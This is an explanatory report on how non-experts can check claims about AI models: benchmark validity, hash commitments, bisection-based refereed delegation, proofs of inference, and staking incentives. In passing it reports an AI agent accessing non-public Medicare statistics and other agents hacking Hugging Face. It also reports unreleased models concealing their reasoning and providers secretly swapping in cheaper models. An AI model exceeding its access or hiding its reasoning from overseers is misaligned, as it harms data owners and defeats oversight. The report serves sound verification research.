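# Verifying claims about AI capabilities, training runs and incidents when the verifier is not an expert

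## What is claimed about AI systems, and why can those who must act on the claims not check them?

Companies that build AI, organisations that test it and governments that regulate it make factual claims about how well a model performs, how its developer trained it and what it did when something went wrong. Legislators, insurers, customers and journalists act on these claims, usually without the means to check them. Some remedies rely on dispute. Someone makes a claim, anyone who doubts it may contest it, often with money at stake on both sides, and a third party who knows less than either decides who is right. Computer scientists designed early schemes of this sort to check calculations run on machines they did not trust. AI researchers later proposed related schemes in which two informed parties argue in front of a less informed judge.

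### Capability, training and incident claims

A capability claim is about what a model can or cannot do. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University brief for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), opens with OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" on graduate exams for its model GPT-4 and Anthropic's claim of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for its model Claude. The evidence for such a claim is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* calls a score that a developer reports for its own model "a claim, not an audited fact". Anyone who has both the questions and the model can check the score by running the test again.

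It is harder to settle whether the score supports the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask what exactly the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Their worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They find a claim about general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported. To make that claim, a developer would have to show, among other things, that the result carries over to logical puzzles or philosophy.

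Behind these verdicts stands a distinction between a criterion, which a test can measure directly (arithmetic accuracy, say), and a construct, which it cannot (intelligence). To decide whether a test bears out a claim, the authors ask:

- whether it covers all the relevant cases (content validity);
- whether it agrees with an established standard (criterion validity);
- whether it measures the intended ability and not, for instance, skill at taking tests (construct validity);
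- whether the result holds in other settings (external validity);
- what follows in the real world when people interpret and use the scores (consequential validity).

The brief calls its own scoring of GPQA subjective, and a developer could reasonably contest parts of it. A machine can recount the correct answers, but someone has to weigh arguments to decide whether those answers amount to "reasoning". The brief also recommends that, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare, developers state which capability claims their tests support and why. Anyone who doubts a claim would then at least have a fixed statement to challenge.

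Developers also claim that models cannot do certain things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. One successful attempt would refute such a claim, but even a hundred failures would not prove it, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Disputes over the benchmarks themselves make checking harder still.

A training claim is about how a model was made, including who trained it, on what data and with how much computing power. AI companies have accused rivals this year of distillation campaigns, as Constantin notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A company that replies "we used only our own data" makes a training claim, and in principle repeating the computation would settle it. Training is a very long calculation, and the same data, code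 and random choices should produce the same or very nearly the same weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. But the developer normally keeps the data and the weights secret, and few outsiders own enough chips to repeat the work.

An incident claim concerns what happened and why. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for the conduct of an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools. On 18 June the agent had accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI, the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, while reviewing its records after its agents had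 hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and told the government on 10 September.

Nobody can repeat the events of that day in June, so anyone checking the account would have to rely on logs and witnesses. OpenAI holds the agent's logs and employs the people who read them. Some claims in the account are also harder to check than others. Access records may show which files the agent opened, but "searching for answers" is an explanation of its behaviour, and two competent readers of the same log might disagree about it.

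### Knowledge, computing power, money and access

People who must act on claims about AI systems fail to check them for four reasons, and addressing one often does not help with the others.

Legislators cannot check these claims mostly because they lack the technical knowledge. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and had found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Even if Anthropic had handed over every transcript, the members would still have needed to know what a break-in looks like in an agent's log and what kind of search would miss one. A person in that position needs an expert who has a reason to look for flaws in the claim, and a way of arguing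 about them that a layperson can follow.

A small evaluator, an outside organisation that tests developers' models, may know exactly which calculation to repeat but own too few machines to repeat it. Running Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, took eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips in a comparison described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Training a model of that size takes vastly more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) treats rerunning large models locally as infeasible for the clients of cloud services. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) observed that users must likewise take developers' benchmark results "at face value", because repeating the tests is costly or impossible. The remedy is to make the check smaller. Bisection,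 for example, narrows a disagreement about a long computation to a single step, which a weak computer can repeat.

An insurer can hire experts and rent machines, but only as far as the premium on a policy will pay for them. Specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, while the reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for model errors of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Underwriters often base such policies on simulated tests of the model's error rate. If the annual premium on a $50 million policy were 2% (an invented figure), $1 million would have to cover expected losses, overheads and all the checking. An insurer can also decline the risk. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists standard clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative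 AI. A rule that makes the losing side pay for the check would help with a shortage of money.

Journalists often lack access to the evidence they need to check claims about AI systems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* recounts a recent Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at the two companies had concealed how they reach their answers. An outside reporter cannot run an unreleased model, and readers cannot question unnamed sources. Experts can lack access too. Ho and Martin describe an elite law school, with specialists in AI governance on its faculty, whose licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The published record is also partial, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists selective disclosure among the biases in the evidence that reaches policymakers. Outsiders can get the missing evidence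 only through a legal duty, a contract or the developer's consent.

### The parts of a dispute scheme

A homeowner pays a builder to lay a drainpipe 80 centimetres under her lawn. By the time she comes home, he has filled in the trench, and she knows nothing about drains.

The builder, who is the claimant, asserts that the whole pipe lies at least 80 centimetres deep and deposits £1,000 with a third party as his stake, or bond. Anyone may dispute the claim for fourteen days, a period called the challenge window. If nobody does, the homeowner accepts the claim and the builder gets his money back. A claim therefore stands unless someone objects in time, which computer scientists call optimistic verification.

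Suppose a neighbour watched the work and thinks the pipe runs too shallow near the gate. She becomes the challenger, deposits £200 and names the spot. A referee digs one hole there and measures the depth with a ruler. This small mechanical check settles the dispute, and the referee doesn't need to understand drainage. If the depth is 60 centimetres, the builder loses his stake (called slashing) and part of it goes to the neighbour for her trouble. If it is 80, she loses hers, which discourages idle complaints.

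Now suppose that the lawn floods in November, and the builder blames tree roots. The homeowner can't settle the cause with a ruler, so she needs a judge to hear both sides, look at the available evidence and form an opinion. The judge may know little more about drains than she does, and may side with whoever argues better.

The homeowner did not have to learn the trade in either case. She depended on a neighbour who recognised a shallow pipe, could see over the fence, could spare £200 and thought the reward was worth the effort. If any of these conditions had been missing, nobody would have challenged the false claim.

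Public arguments about AI rarely have this structure. In September Uljan Sharka, the head of a European AI company, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety, as VandeHei reported in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (2026). This was a kind of challenge, but a newspaper interview does not require the accuser to deposit anything or the accused to answer by a given date, and nobody is assigned to decide who is right.

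### Hashes and commitments

A buried pipe stays where it is during the fourteen days, but a computer file may change. A claimant who can quietly alter the evidence after a challenge can avoid losing, so dispute schemes for digital claims begin by securing the evidence against changes.

The tool for this is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, often 64 of them. The same file always gives the same string. Change one comma and an entirely different string comes out. With a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that share a string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a file today, keep the file secret, and show it to a referee next year. The referee computes the hash again and compares. The published string is a commitment. (If the file is short and easy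 to guess, the developer has to mix in a long random number first. Otherwise an outsider could hash every test score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.)

Model weights are very large files, so it helps to commit to them with a Merkle tree, as Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside sealed-off parts of a server, does. The software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes together, level by level, until a single "root" hash remains. The root is the public commitment. Where the weights are public, anyone can run the same tool and check whether the roots match. The tree also lets a claimant reveal one block without the rest, which a referee needs in order to examine one small piece of a very large computation. If each level joins the hashes in pairs, a file of a million blocks has about twenty levels, and twenty hashes are enough to show that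 a given block belongs to the committed file.

A commitment, such as a published hash, can only show whether a record was changed later. If a developer had published a hash of its agents' logs at the end of June, an inquiry in October could check that it was reading the same logs. The hash would not show whether those logs were complete or accurate to begin with.

### Trusting an inspector, or demanding a proof

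The homeowner could instead hire a surveyor, who has the knowledge and, with permission to dig, the access. This is often the obvious choice, but she then has to trust one person's report, and she should worry if the builder picked the surveyor. Like that builder, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews their models, and some of their contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

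Or she could demand a proof that anyone can check, such as a gauge on every metre of pipe that can be read from the lawn. The gauges would be expensive for the builder to install, but any passer-by could read them. A cryptographic version now exists for one kind of AI claim. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each reply. An evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. Help Net Security reports that with the prototype, FlashProve, checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, while producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Experts are still needed, because Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, and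 somebody has to compare them by hand.

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems proposes a method between statistical fingerprinting and full proofs, in which a provider makes a binding record of its work as it goes and submits to an audit afterwards. It argues that a dishonest provider can fool fingerprinting and that full proofs take too much computation for everyday service.

A proof of this kind works only for a claim that is entirely a calculation, such as "these weights produced this reply." No one knows how to write one for "the agent was only searching for answers," so a parliament that wants to test OpenAI's explanation has to rely on an inspector or hear a dispute.

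## How can a referee settle a dispute about a computation it could not run?

In refereed delegation, a client that cannot run a long computation gives it to two or more parties it does not trust. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds out which one is wrong. The client can act as the referee. The same procedure works when a challenger repeats a claimant's training run and gets a different result from the one the claimant announced.

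### Finding one step to redo

In a 2013 paper, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum built a procedure for settling such disputes. If two parties start with the same data and follow the same instructions but get different results, there must be a first step that both began in the same state and ended in different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, so the referee only has to find it and redo it.

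In a small example, two parties run a 16-step computation that starts at 7. At each step they multiply the current number by 3, add the step number and keep the last two digits, so step 1 gives 22 and step 2 gives 68. The claimant says the final number is 65, and the challenger says it is 79. The referee can do only one step itself, so it asks both parties for their numbers along the way, starting in the middle.

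| The referee asks for the number after | Claimant | Challenger | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 43 | 43 | 9 to 16 |
| Step 12 | 67 | 61 | 9 to 12 |
| Step 10 | 24 | 24 | 11 and 12 |
| Step 11 | 85 | 83 | 11 |

Both parties accept that the number after step 10 was 24. The referee works out 24 × 3 + 11 = 83, and the claimant loses. Each question halved the disputed stretch, from 16 steps to 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is why this search is called bisection. A million steps would take 20 questions, and a billion would take 30.

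A dishonest party gains nothing by also lying when it answers the referee's questions. All the honest party's numbers are correct, so any number the two parties agree on is correct. The referee always keeps a stretch of steps that begins with an agreed number and ends with a disputed one. When only one step remains, it starts from a correct number, so the referee's own calculation must match the honest party's. If the claimant had given 44 as the number after step 8, the referee would have searched steps 1 to 8 and found a false step there instead.

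Theorists call a procedure like this complete if an honest party can always get a true result accepted, and sound if a dishonest party has at most a very small chance of getting a false result accepted. Bisection is both complete and sound as long as one of the two parties is honest.

### From a training run to one multiplication

Canetti and his co-authors had ordinary computer programs in mind, where a step is one instruction to the processor. A step in AI training is much bigger. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how to change each weight to reduce the errors, and makes those changes. The state after each step consists of the weights and the records of the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. With Adam, a common optimiser, those records take up twice as much space as the weights.

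*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to computations of this kind. The parties send the referee hashes of their states because the states are many gigabytes in size. But hashing took about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing the states from a million steps one after another would take nearly six months.

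The parties therefore save and hash the state only at intervals. Such a saved state is a checkpoint. Suppose that a run has a million steps and that each party sends 100 hashes in every round:

1. Each party has saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds that they first differ at checkpoint 38, so the dispute lies between steps 370,001 and 380,000.
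2. Both parties go back to checkpoint 37, on which they agree, and repeat those 10,000 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The new hashes narrow the dispute to 100 steps.
3. Both parties repeat those 100 steps and hash the state after each one. The referee now knows the exact step at which they parted.

Hashes are so short that sending a hundred at once is quicker than holding the extra rounds needed to halve the run each time, as in the small example.

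Each party has repeated 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. In general, with N checkpoints at each level, each party repeats 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on of the run. That is under 1.1% with 100 checkpoints and under 6% with 20. Fewer checkpoints take less storage, however. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100.

A single training step of a large model is still too much for a weak referee to run. But a step consists of many smaller operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, whose outputs become the inputs of other operations. The parties repeat the disputed step and write a short record of each operation, which names the operation, the operations before and after it, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Each party then sends the referee the hashes of these records in order. The referee checks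 that each party's hashes combine into the checkpoint hash that party sent earlier, which prevents either party from changing its account partway through. The referee then finds the first hash that differs between the parties, and both must reveal the record behind it.

What the referee does next depends on the difference:

- If the parties name different operations, or connect them differently, the referee looks at the agreed design of the model to see who is right.
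- If they disagree about an input that comes from the starting checkpoint, each must show with a Merkle proof that its version belongs to that checkpoint, and only the honest party can. If the input comes from an earlier operation, the referee looks it up in the record of that operation, on which the parties agree.
- If they agree on the inputs and disagree about the output, the referee asks for the inputs and redoes the operation.

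The referee calculates something only in the last of these cases. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the work of running the model. The largest operation in most language models is a matrix multiplication, which the referee can split into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop has more than enough memory for that. The figures for repeated steps and storage are calculated, whereas the paper's experiments measured the overhead of making two honest parties get exactly the same result.

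### Why honest parties can disagree

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change the result, even when the computer follows the rounding rules. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

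Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split long sums into parts and work on them at the same time. How they split a sum depends on the chip and the software, and it affects rounding, so two honest parties with different chips can end up with slightly different weights. Even a slight difference gives the weights completely different hashes. Bisection would then lead the referee to a harmless difference in rounding, and the referee would rule against whichever party's chip rounds differently from its own. Refereed delegation would no longer be complete, because an honest party could lose.

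Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, measured how often this happens. They work for Eigen Labs, the company behind the platform the paper describes. When they compared two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H100, none of the hashes matched, although the model's raw scores differed by only about 0.0000001. When they used only H100s and fixed the software versions, all 10,000 runs matched, and their modified matrix multiplication ran at 95–98% of normal speed.

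Requiring one type of chip adds little expense for those who already own it, but it excludes challengers who don't. EigenAI also doesn't use bisection. In a dispute, a committee repeats the whole request and votes on whether the result is identical, and the company that ran the model loses its stake unless at least two-thirds of the votes confirm its answer. One honest member is enough to notice a false answer, but dishonest members with more than a third of the votes could get an honest company punished.

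### Forcing identical results

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different chips add in the same order. Every number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip compute many of these sums at once, in any order, but fixes the order of the additions inside each sum, which leaves some of the chip idle.

On an A100, RepOps made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 58% slower at answering and 67% slower in training. The slowdown varied a lot with the chip and the model. On the T4, a GPU with less memory, the same model took 374% longer to train. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ran 98% slower on a larger A100, and light fine-tuning (adjusting a small part of the model) took 126% longer. The researchers could not test full training of that model because it did not fit in their GPUs' memory.

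These figures also slightly understate the overhead of RepOps. They compare it with ordinary software that uses 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly use 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, so many would also need the extra memory and time that 32-bit numbers take. RepOps guarantees identical results only when each party runs the whole model on one GPU. Developers increasingly spread a model over many GPUs, and Arun and colleagues leave that case to future work, so a referee could not yet use RepOps to settle a dispute about the training of one of today's largest models.

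Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a different method in 2024. The parties calculate with extra digits, round the result back, and keep a log of borderline cases so that others can round the same way. *Verde* reports that this slowed the training of GPT-2, an older language model, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, which is less than RepOps does. But the log grew by 18 megabytes at every training step, or 18 terabytes over a million steps, and the method fails if any rounding error is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

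### Accepting a small difference

The parties can also use different chips if they agree in advance how far apart two honest results may be. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets these limits before anyone makes a claim, by running the model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU and recording how much the outputs of each operation differ between chips. The published tolerance for each operation is three times the largest differences recorded, to leave a safety margin.

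The claimant then runs the model and publishes a commitment to the answer. A challenger who repeats the run and finds a difference beyond the tolerance can open a dispute. The claimant divides the operations into slices, and the challenger names the first slice whose output is out of tolerance. They repeat this on the named slice until one operation is left. The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Splitting in half each time took 11 to 13 rounds, but for one of the models, splitting into twelve or more slices took about three.

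The parties can settle the last operation in either of two ways. One is a mathematical limit on the rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, a single addition can change the result by a fraction of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of k + 1 numbers, the total error is at most

ku / (1 − ku) × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 4,097 numbers, k is 4,096 and the limit is about 0.024% of that sum, which assumes the worst case, where all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, the total error stays below about 4u√k with a probability of at least 99.93%. Here that is about 0.0015%, a sixteenth of the worst-case limit. A machine can check an output against either limit. Honest rounding cannot exceed the worst-case limit, and is very unlikely to exceed the smaller one if the errors meet those two conditions.

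In the two language models that Yao and colleagues tested, the actual differences between chips were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits, so a cheat has some room to change the numbers without exceeding the limits. To find out how much, the researchers attacked their own system, making small changes throughout the computation to alter the model's answer. Under the worst-case limit, up to 58.6% of the attacks on BERT-large, an older language model, succeeded. Under the stricter limit, none succeeded on BERT-large, but up to 2.4% did on Qwen3-8B, a more recent model with 8 billion parameters.

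No attack succeeded against the tolerances measured on real chips, even when the researchers made them three times looser. The system also raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest inputs. This is good evidence but not proof, since someone may find a better attack. However, to apply the measured tolerances to the last operation, a small committee has to repeat that operation and vote, and most of its members must be honest. The calculated limit doesn't depend on an honest majority, but it lets a few attacks through.

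The settings TAO requires of the claimant slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. The challenger has to run the whole model once to notice a problem. Across the four models tested, a dispute then took the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a full run.

Tolerances need updating, since new chips or software may round in ways that nobody has measured. When a model generates text and two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and everything after it. Yao and colleagues suggest a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between near-ties. In training, small differences carry over from one step to the next. *OVIG* (2026) applies a tolerance here by treating a range of slightly different training runs as honest, and has an audit committee replay the training, but it does not cover attacks on the optimiser's records.

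### The price of a proof instead

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a challenger. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a model with only 125 million parameters, proving a single pass took more than a minute, and proving one training step took about 15 minutes.

The computation needed for a proof has since fallen. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step. Anthropic's FlashProve needs less computation, but it covers only a model's replies, not its training. The figures below come from different chips and tasks, so comparisons between them are only rough.

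| Method | Task | Cost, where a normal run is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute with identical results (Arun and colleagues) | Training a 1-billion-parameter model | 1.67 for each of at least two parties |
| Dispute with tolerances (Yao and colleagues) | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.003 for the claimant and about 1 for the challenger, plus 0.46 to 1 if they go to a dispute |
| Proof (FlashProve) | Running a model | 72 to 94 |
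| Proof (systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed) | Light fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 |

At these rates, proving one day of fine-tuning would take nearly three years on the same machine. Two parties using RepOps would need less than two days each if the slowdown were the same as for the 1-billion-parameter model.

Proofs are slow largely because they account for every intermediate number, using arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers first. This avoids the rounding problem, but the proof is then about a slightly different version of the model. Checking can also be slow. With the fine-tuning system VeriLoRA, it took 14–31% as long as producing the proof, and many times longer than the training step itself. A checker who has the right GPU and is allowed to see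 the data would do better to repeat the step.

Some newer work avoids proving every step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers proof that a finished model performs as well as its developer claims on inputs that an auditor picks, so the cost does not grow with the length of the training run. Its proving times are sums of separate measurements for each operation, however, and not timings of a complete run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and reveals only a few that the client picks at random. This takes milliseconds, but it gives the client a chance of catching a cheat and not a certainty. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*, the method also extends to two competing providers, with bisection to settle their disagreements. (The foundation supports a blockchain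 that uses bisection itself.)

There are much larger claims too. The company Attestable says it can prove 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. In August, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* pointed out that outsiders had no way to repeat the test and that Attestable had not said which proof system it uses.

### What one honest party guarantees

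If at least one party is honest, the referee in Verde accepts that party's result and shows that all the others are wrong. This holds for any number of parties, because the referee can take them two at a time and the honest one wins every dispute. Dishonest parties cannot outvote the honest one, but each of them adds another dispute.

If all the parties are dishonest and their results differ, the referee still accepts one wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the referee never checks it. A proof protects the client in both situations. Anyone who relies on a dispute needs some reason to believe that at least one party is honest, competent and free of the others' faults. Arun and colleagues warn, for instance, against parties that all rent machines in the same data centre. They also note that somebody has to pay the parties, both for the original work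 and for arguing before the referee.

Refereed delegation leaves the referee little work, but the challenger must still do as much computation as the claimant. A small evaluator with a laptop can referee a dispute about a model with billions of parameters, but only if it finds a challenger with enough chips to repeat the computation. For the largest training runs, that probably means a rival AI company, a big cloud provider or a government. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid the second run, in which a program running alongside the training replays a few randomly chosen steps and builds a certificate that outsiders can check with little computation.

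Before the computation starts, the parties must also agree on everything that affects its result: the model's design and starting weights, the training data and their order, the optimiser's settings, the random choices and how numbers are rounded. The challenger needs all of this to repeat the run, and the referee must be able to inspect any part in dispute. Yao and colleagues therefore limit their system to models that are public or that authorised checkers may run. This method cannot check the training claims of a developer that keeps its data and weights secret.

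Even with full access, the referee can settle only whether the agreed procedure produces the announced result. Suppose a company says it trained a model on its own data, and a rival suspects distillation. The company hands over its data and code, a challenger repeats the run, and the weights match exactly. This establishes which data produced the model, but repeating the run cannot show whether some of the text in that data came from the rival's model.

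## Will anyone challenge a false claim when checking is costly?

A referee can settle a dispute with little work, but someone has to start it, and a challenger who repeats a whole training run may well find that the claim was true. The usual reward for a successful challenge is a share of the dishonest claimant's stake. That share has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing wrong, and the challenger gets it only if the referee rules correctly.

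### The life of a staked claim

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, describe a protocol for many kinds of claim, from tests of AI models to audits of software. One of their examples is the claim that a model rejects requests for prohibited content. If a developer made that claim, the protocol would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes the claim, the evidence for it and the rules for testing it, and deposits a bond.
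2. During the challenge window, anyone who can show that the claim is false may dispute it by depositing a bond too (a counter-bond).
3. If somebody does, the network picks one or more judges, who have also deposited bonds, to rule on the dispute.
4. The ruling opens a new challenge window. Anyone who thinks the judges were wrong can put up money for an appeal, and new judges hear it. This continues until a ruling goes unchallenged.
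5. The protocol slashes the loser's bond and rewards the winner. Judges lose money as well if an appeal overturns their ruling.

Shi and Joo conclude that truth-telling is "strictly dominant", meaning it pays best whatever others do. They reason that a challenger who thinks a claim is false with probability P, and can prove it at a cost of F, expects to gain P times the claimant's bond, minus F. Any bond above F/P therefore makes a challenge profitable. If proving a claim false costs $1,000 and the challenger thinks there is a 10% chance that it is false, the bond must exceed $10,000. Nobody would then make false claims, because they would attract challengers.

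The argument depends on several assumptions:

- If a claim is false, someone can detect the error and demonstrate it at a finite cost.
- That person has the money for a counter-bond and expects the reward to exceed the cost.
- Judges rule correctly, or other judges put their mistakes right on appeal.
- Everyone acts to maximise expected profit.

It is hardest to be sure that someone can demonstrate every error. Bisection makes this realistic when others can repeat the computation, but there may be no evidence that could disprove OpenAI's account of what its agent was trying to do. Even when a check is possible, almost no one may be able to pay for it, as with a $100 million training run. Shi and Joo accept that their protocol should admit only claims that others could feasibly disprove if they were false, which rules out much of what people want to know about AI.

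Even if all four assumptions hold, a bond just above F/P may not deter anyone, because the formula leaves out what the claimant gains by lying. Someone who stood to gain $10 million would come out ahead with a $10,000 bond even if challengers caught 99 such lies in every 100. The paper also uses the same symbol for the chance that a claim is false and the chance that a false claim gets challenged, although the two can differ widely. Whether honesty is the claimant's best choice also depends on what others do, since lying is profitable if nobody checks. Shi and Joo partly recognise this, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate claims that attract little attention, whether or not they expect to profit.

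### How large a stake deters a lie

Suppose that a false claim is worth G to the claimant if nobody catches it, that the chance of being caught is p, and that a claimant who is caught gets nothing from the lie and loses a stake of S. On average the lie brings in (1 − p)G and costs pS. It stops paying when

S > G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of being caught | Stake needed to deter a lie worth $10 million |
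|---|---|
| 5% | $190 million |
| 10% | $90 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 90% | $1.1 million |

Economists have long analysed penalties and detection together. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) list Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and law enforcement as one of the four contributions that founded the modern economic analysis of law.

The formula sets the stake too low if the claimant can keep the proceeds. A company that raises money by citing a false benchmark score may still have the money when somebody refutes the score. The stake must then exceed G/p, which is $200 million if p is 5% and $20 million if p is 50%.

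In theory, a big enough penalty can make up for very rare checks. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) analyses rules of this kind for people who report their own competence, including one it calls "Huge-Penalty". But a scheme that relies on very large stakes selects claimants by wealth, because even an honest start-up cannot deposit $190 million, while one of the largest AI companies perhaps could.

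Raising the chance of detection is usually more practical, and repeated checks help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls on its handling of data and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three yearly audits. For a lie worth $10 million, three audits instead of one would reduce the necessary stake from about $21 million to less than $5 million, if the stake stays locked for three years and the claimant cannot profit in the meantime.

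### Many claims on one stake

A single stake often has to cover a long series of claims. A company that sells access to a model claims with every reply that it ran the model the customer paid for. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a stake large enough to deter one lie can be too small to deter thousands.

Suppose the company has staked $1,000 and saves $2 each time it secretly uses a cheaper model. Auditors check 1% of replies, and the company loses 20% of its stake each time they catch it. The expected penalty for cheating once is 1% × 20% × $1,000, or $2, which cancels the saving. After the first catch, however, the stake is $800, so the expected penalty drops to $1.60, while cheating still saves $2. The expected penalty falls further with each later catch.

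To make up for this, the scheme must multiply the initial stake by at least

1 + δca/(1 − δ),

where c is the share of replies audited, a is the share of the stake slashed, and δ measures how much the company values the next round of business, which depends mostly on how likely it is to stay in the scheme. With the rates above, the stake must be 3.8% larger if δ is 0.95, and about three times as large if δ is 0.999. A company that expects to stay for a long time therefore needs a much bigger stake.

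Shang and colleagues estimate that three existing designs, including EigenAI, would let a cheat earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest provider. They calculated these figures from the designs' rules and the price gap between models, not from observed cheating. Taking the whole stake at the first offence would remove the advantage, but a single mistaken audit would then cost an honest provider its entire stake. They instead propose auditing suspicious providers more often, taking a larger share of the stake from those with a bad record, and keeping the stake locked for a time after a provider leaves. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, this cut the profit from cheating by 31–54%. When the initial penalty was 30% of the stake, cheating was no longer profitable.

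### The verifier's dilemma

The chance of being caught depends on the challengers, who have their own costs to think about. If a check costs C and a successful challenger receives R, and a fraction f of all claims is false, then each check earns fR − C on average. Checking pays only if

f > C/R.

If a check costs $5,000 and the reward for exposing a false claim is $100,000, checking is profitable only when more than one claim in twenty is false. When fewer are false, challengers lose money and stop checking. Claimants can then lie safely, so false claims increase until checking pays again. The share of false claims settles near the cost of a check divided by the reward (C/R), here 5%, where challengers break even on average.

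This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, and *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version of it. If checkers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something, then no system of rewards and penalties can produce a stable outcome in which claimants always tell the truth and checkers always check. If claimants never lied, each checker would do better by reporting "success" without checking.

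The dilemma has arisen in Bitcoin, which depends on "miners" who add batches of transactions to a shared ledger and are supposed to check one another's work without pay. On 4 July 2015 the ledger split, temporarily disrupting the whole network, and *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes the split to this lack of incentive.

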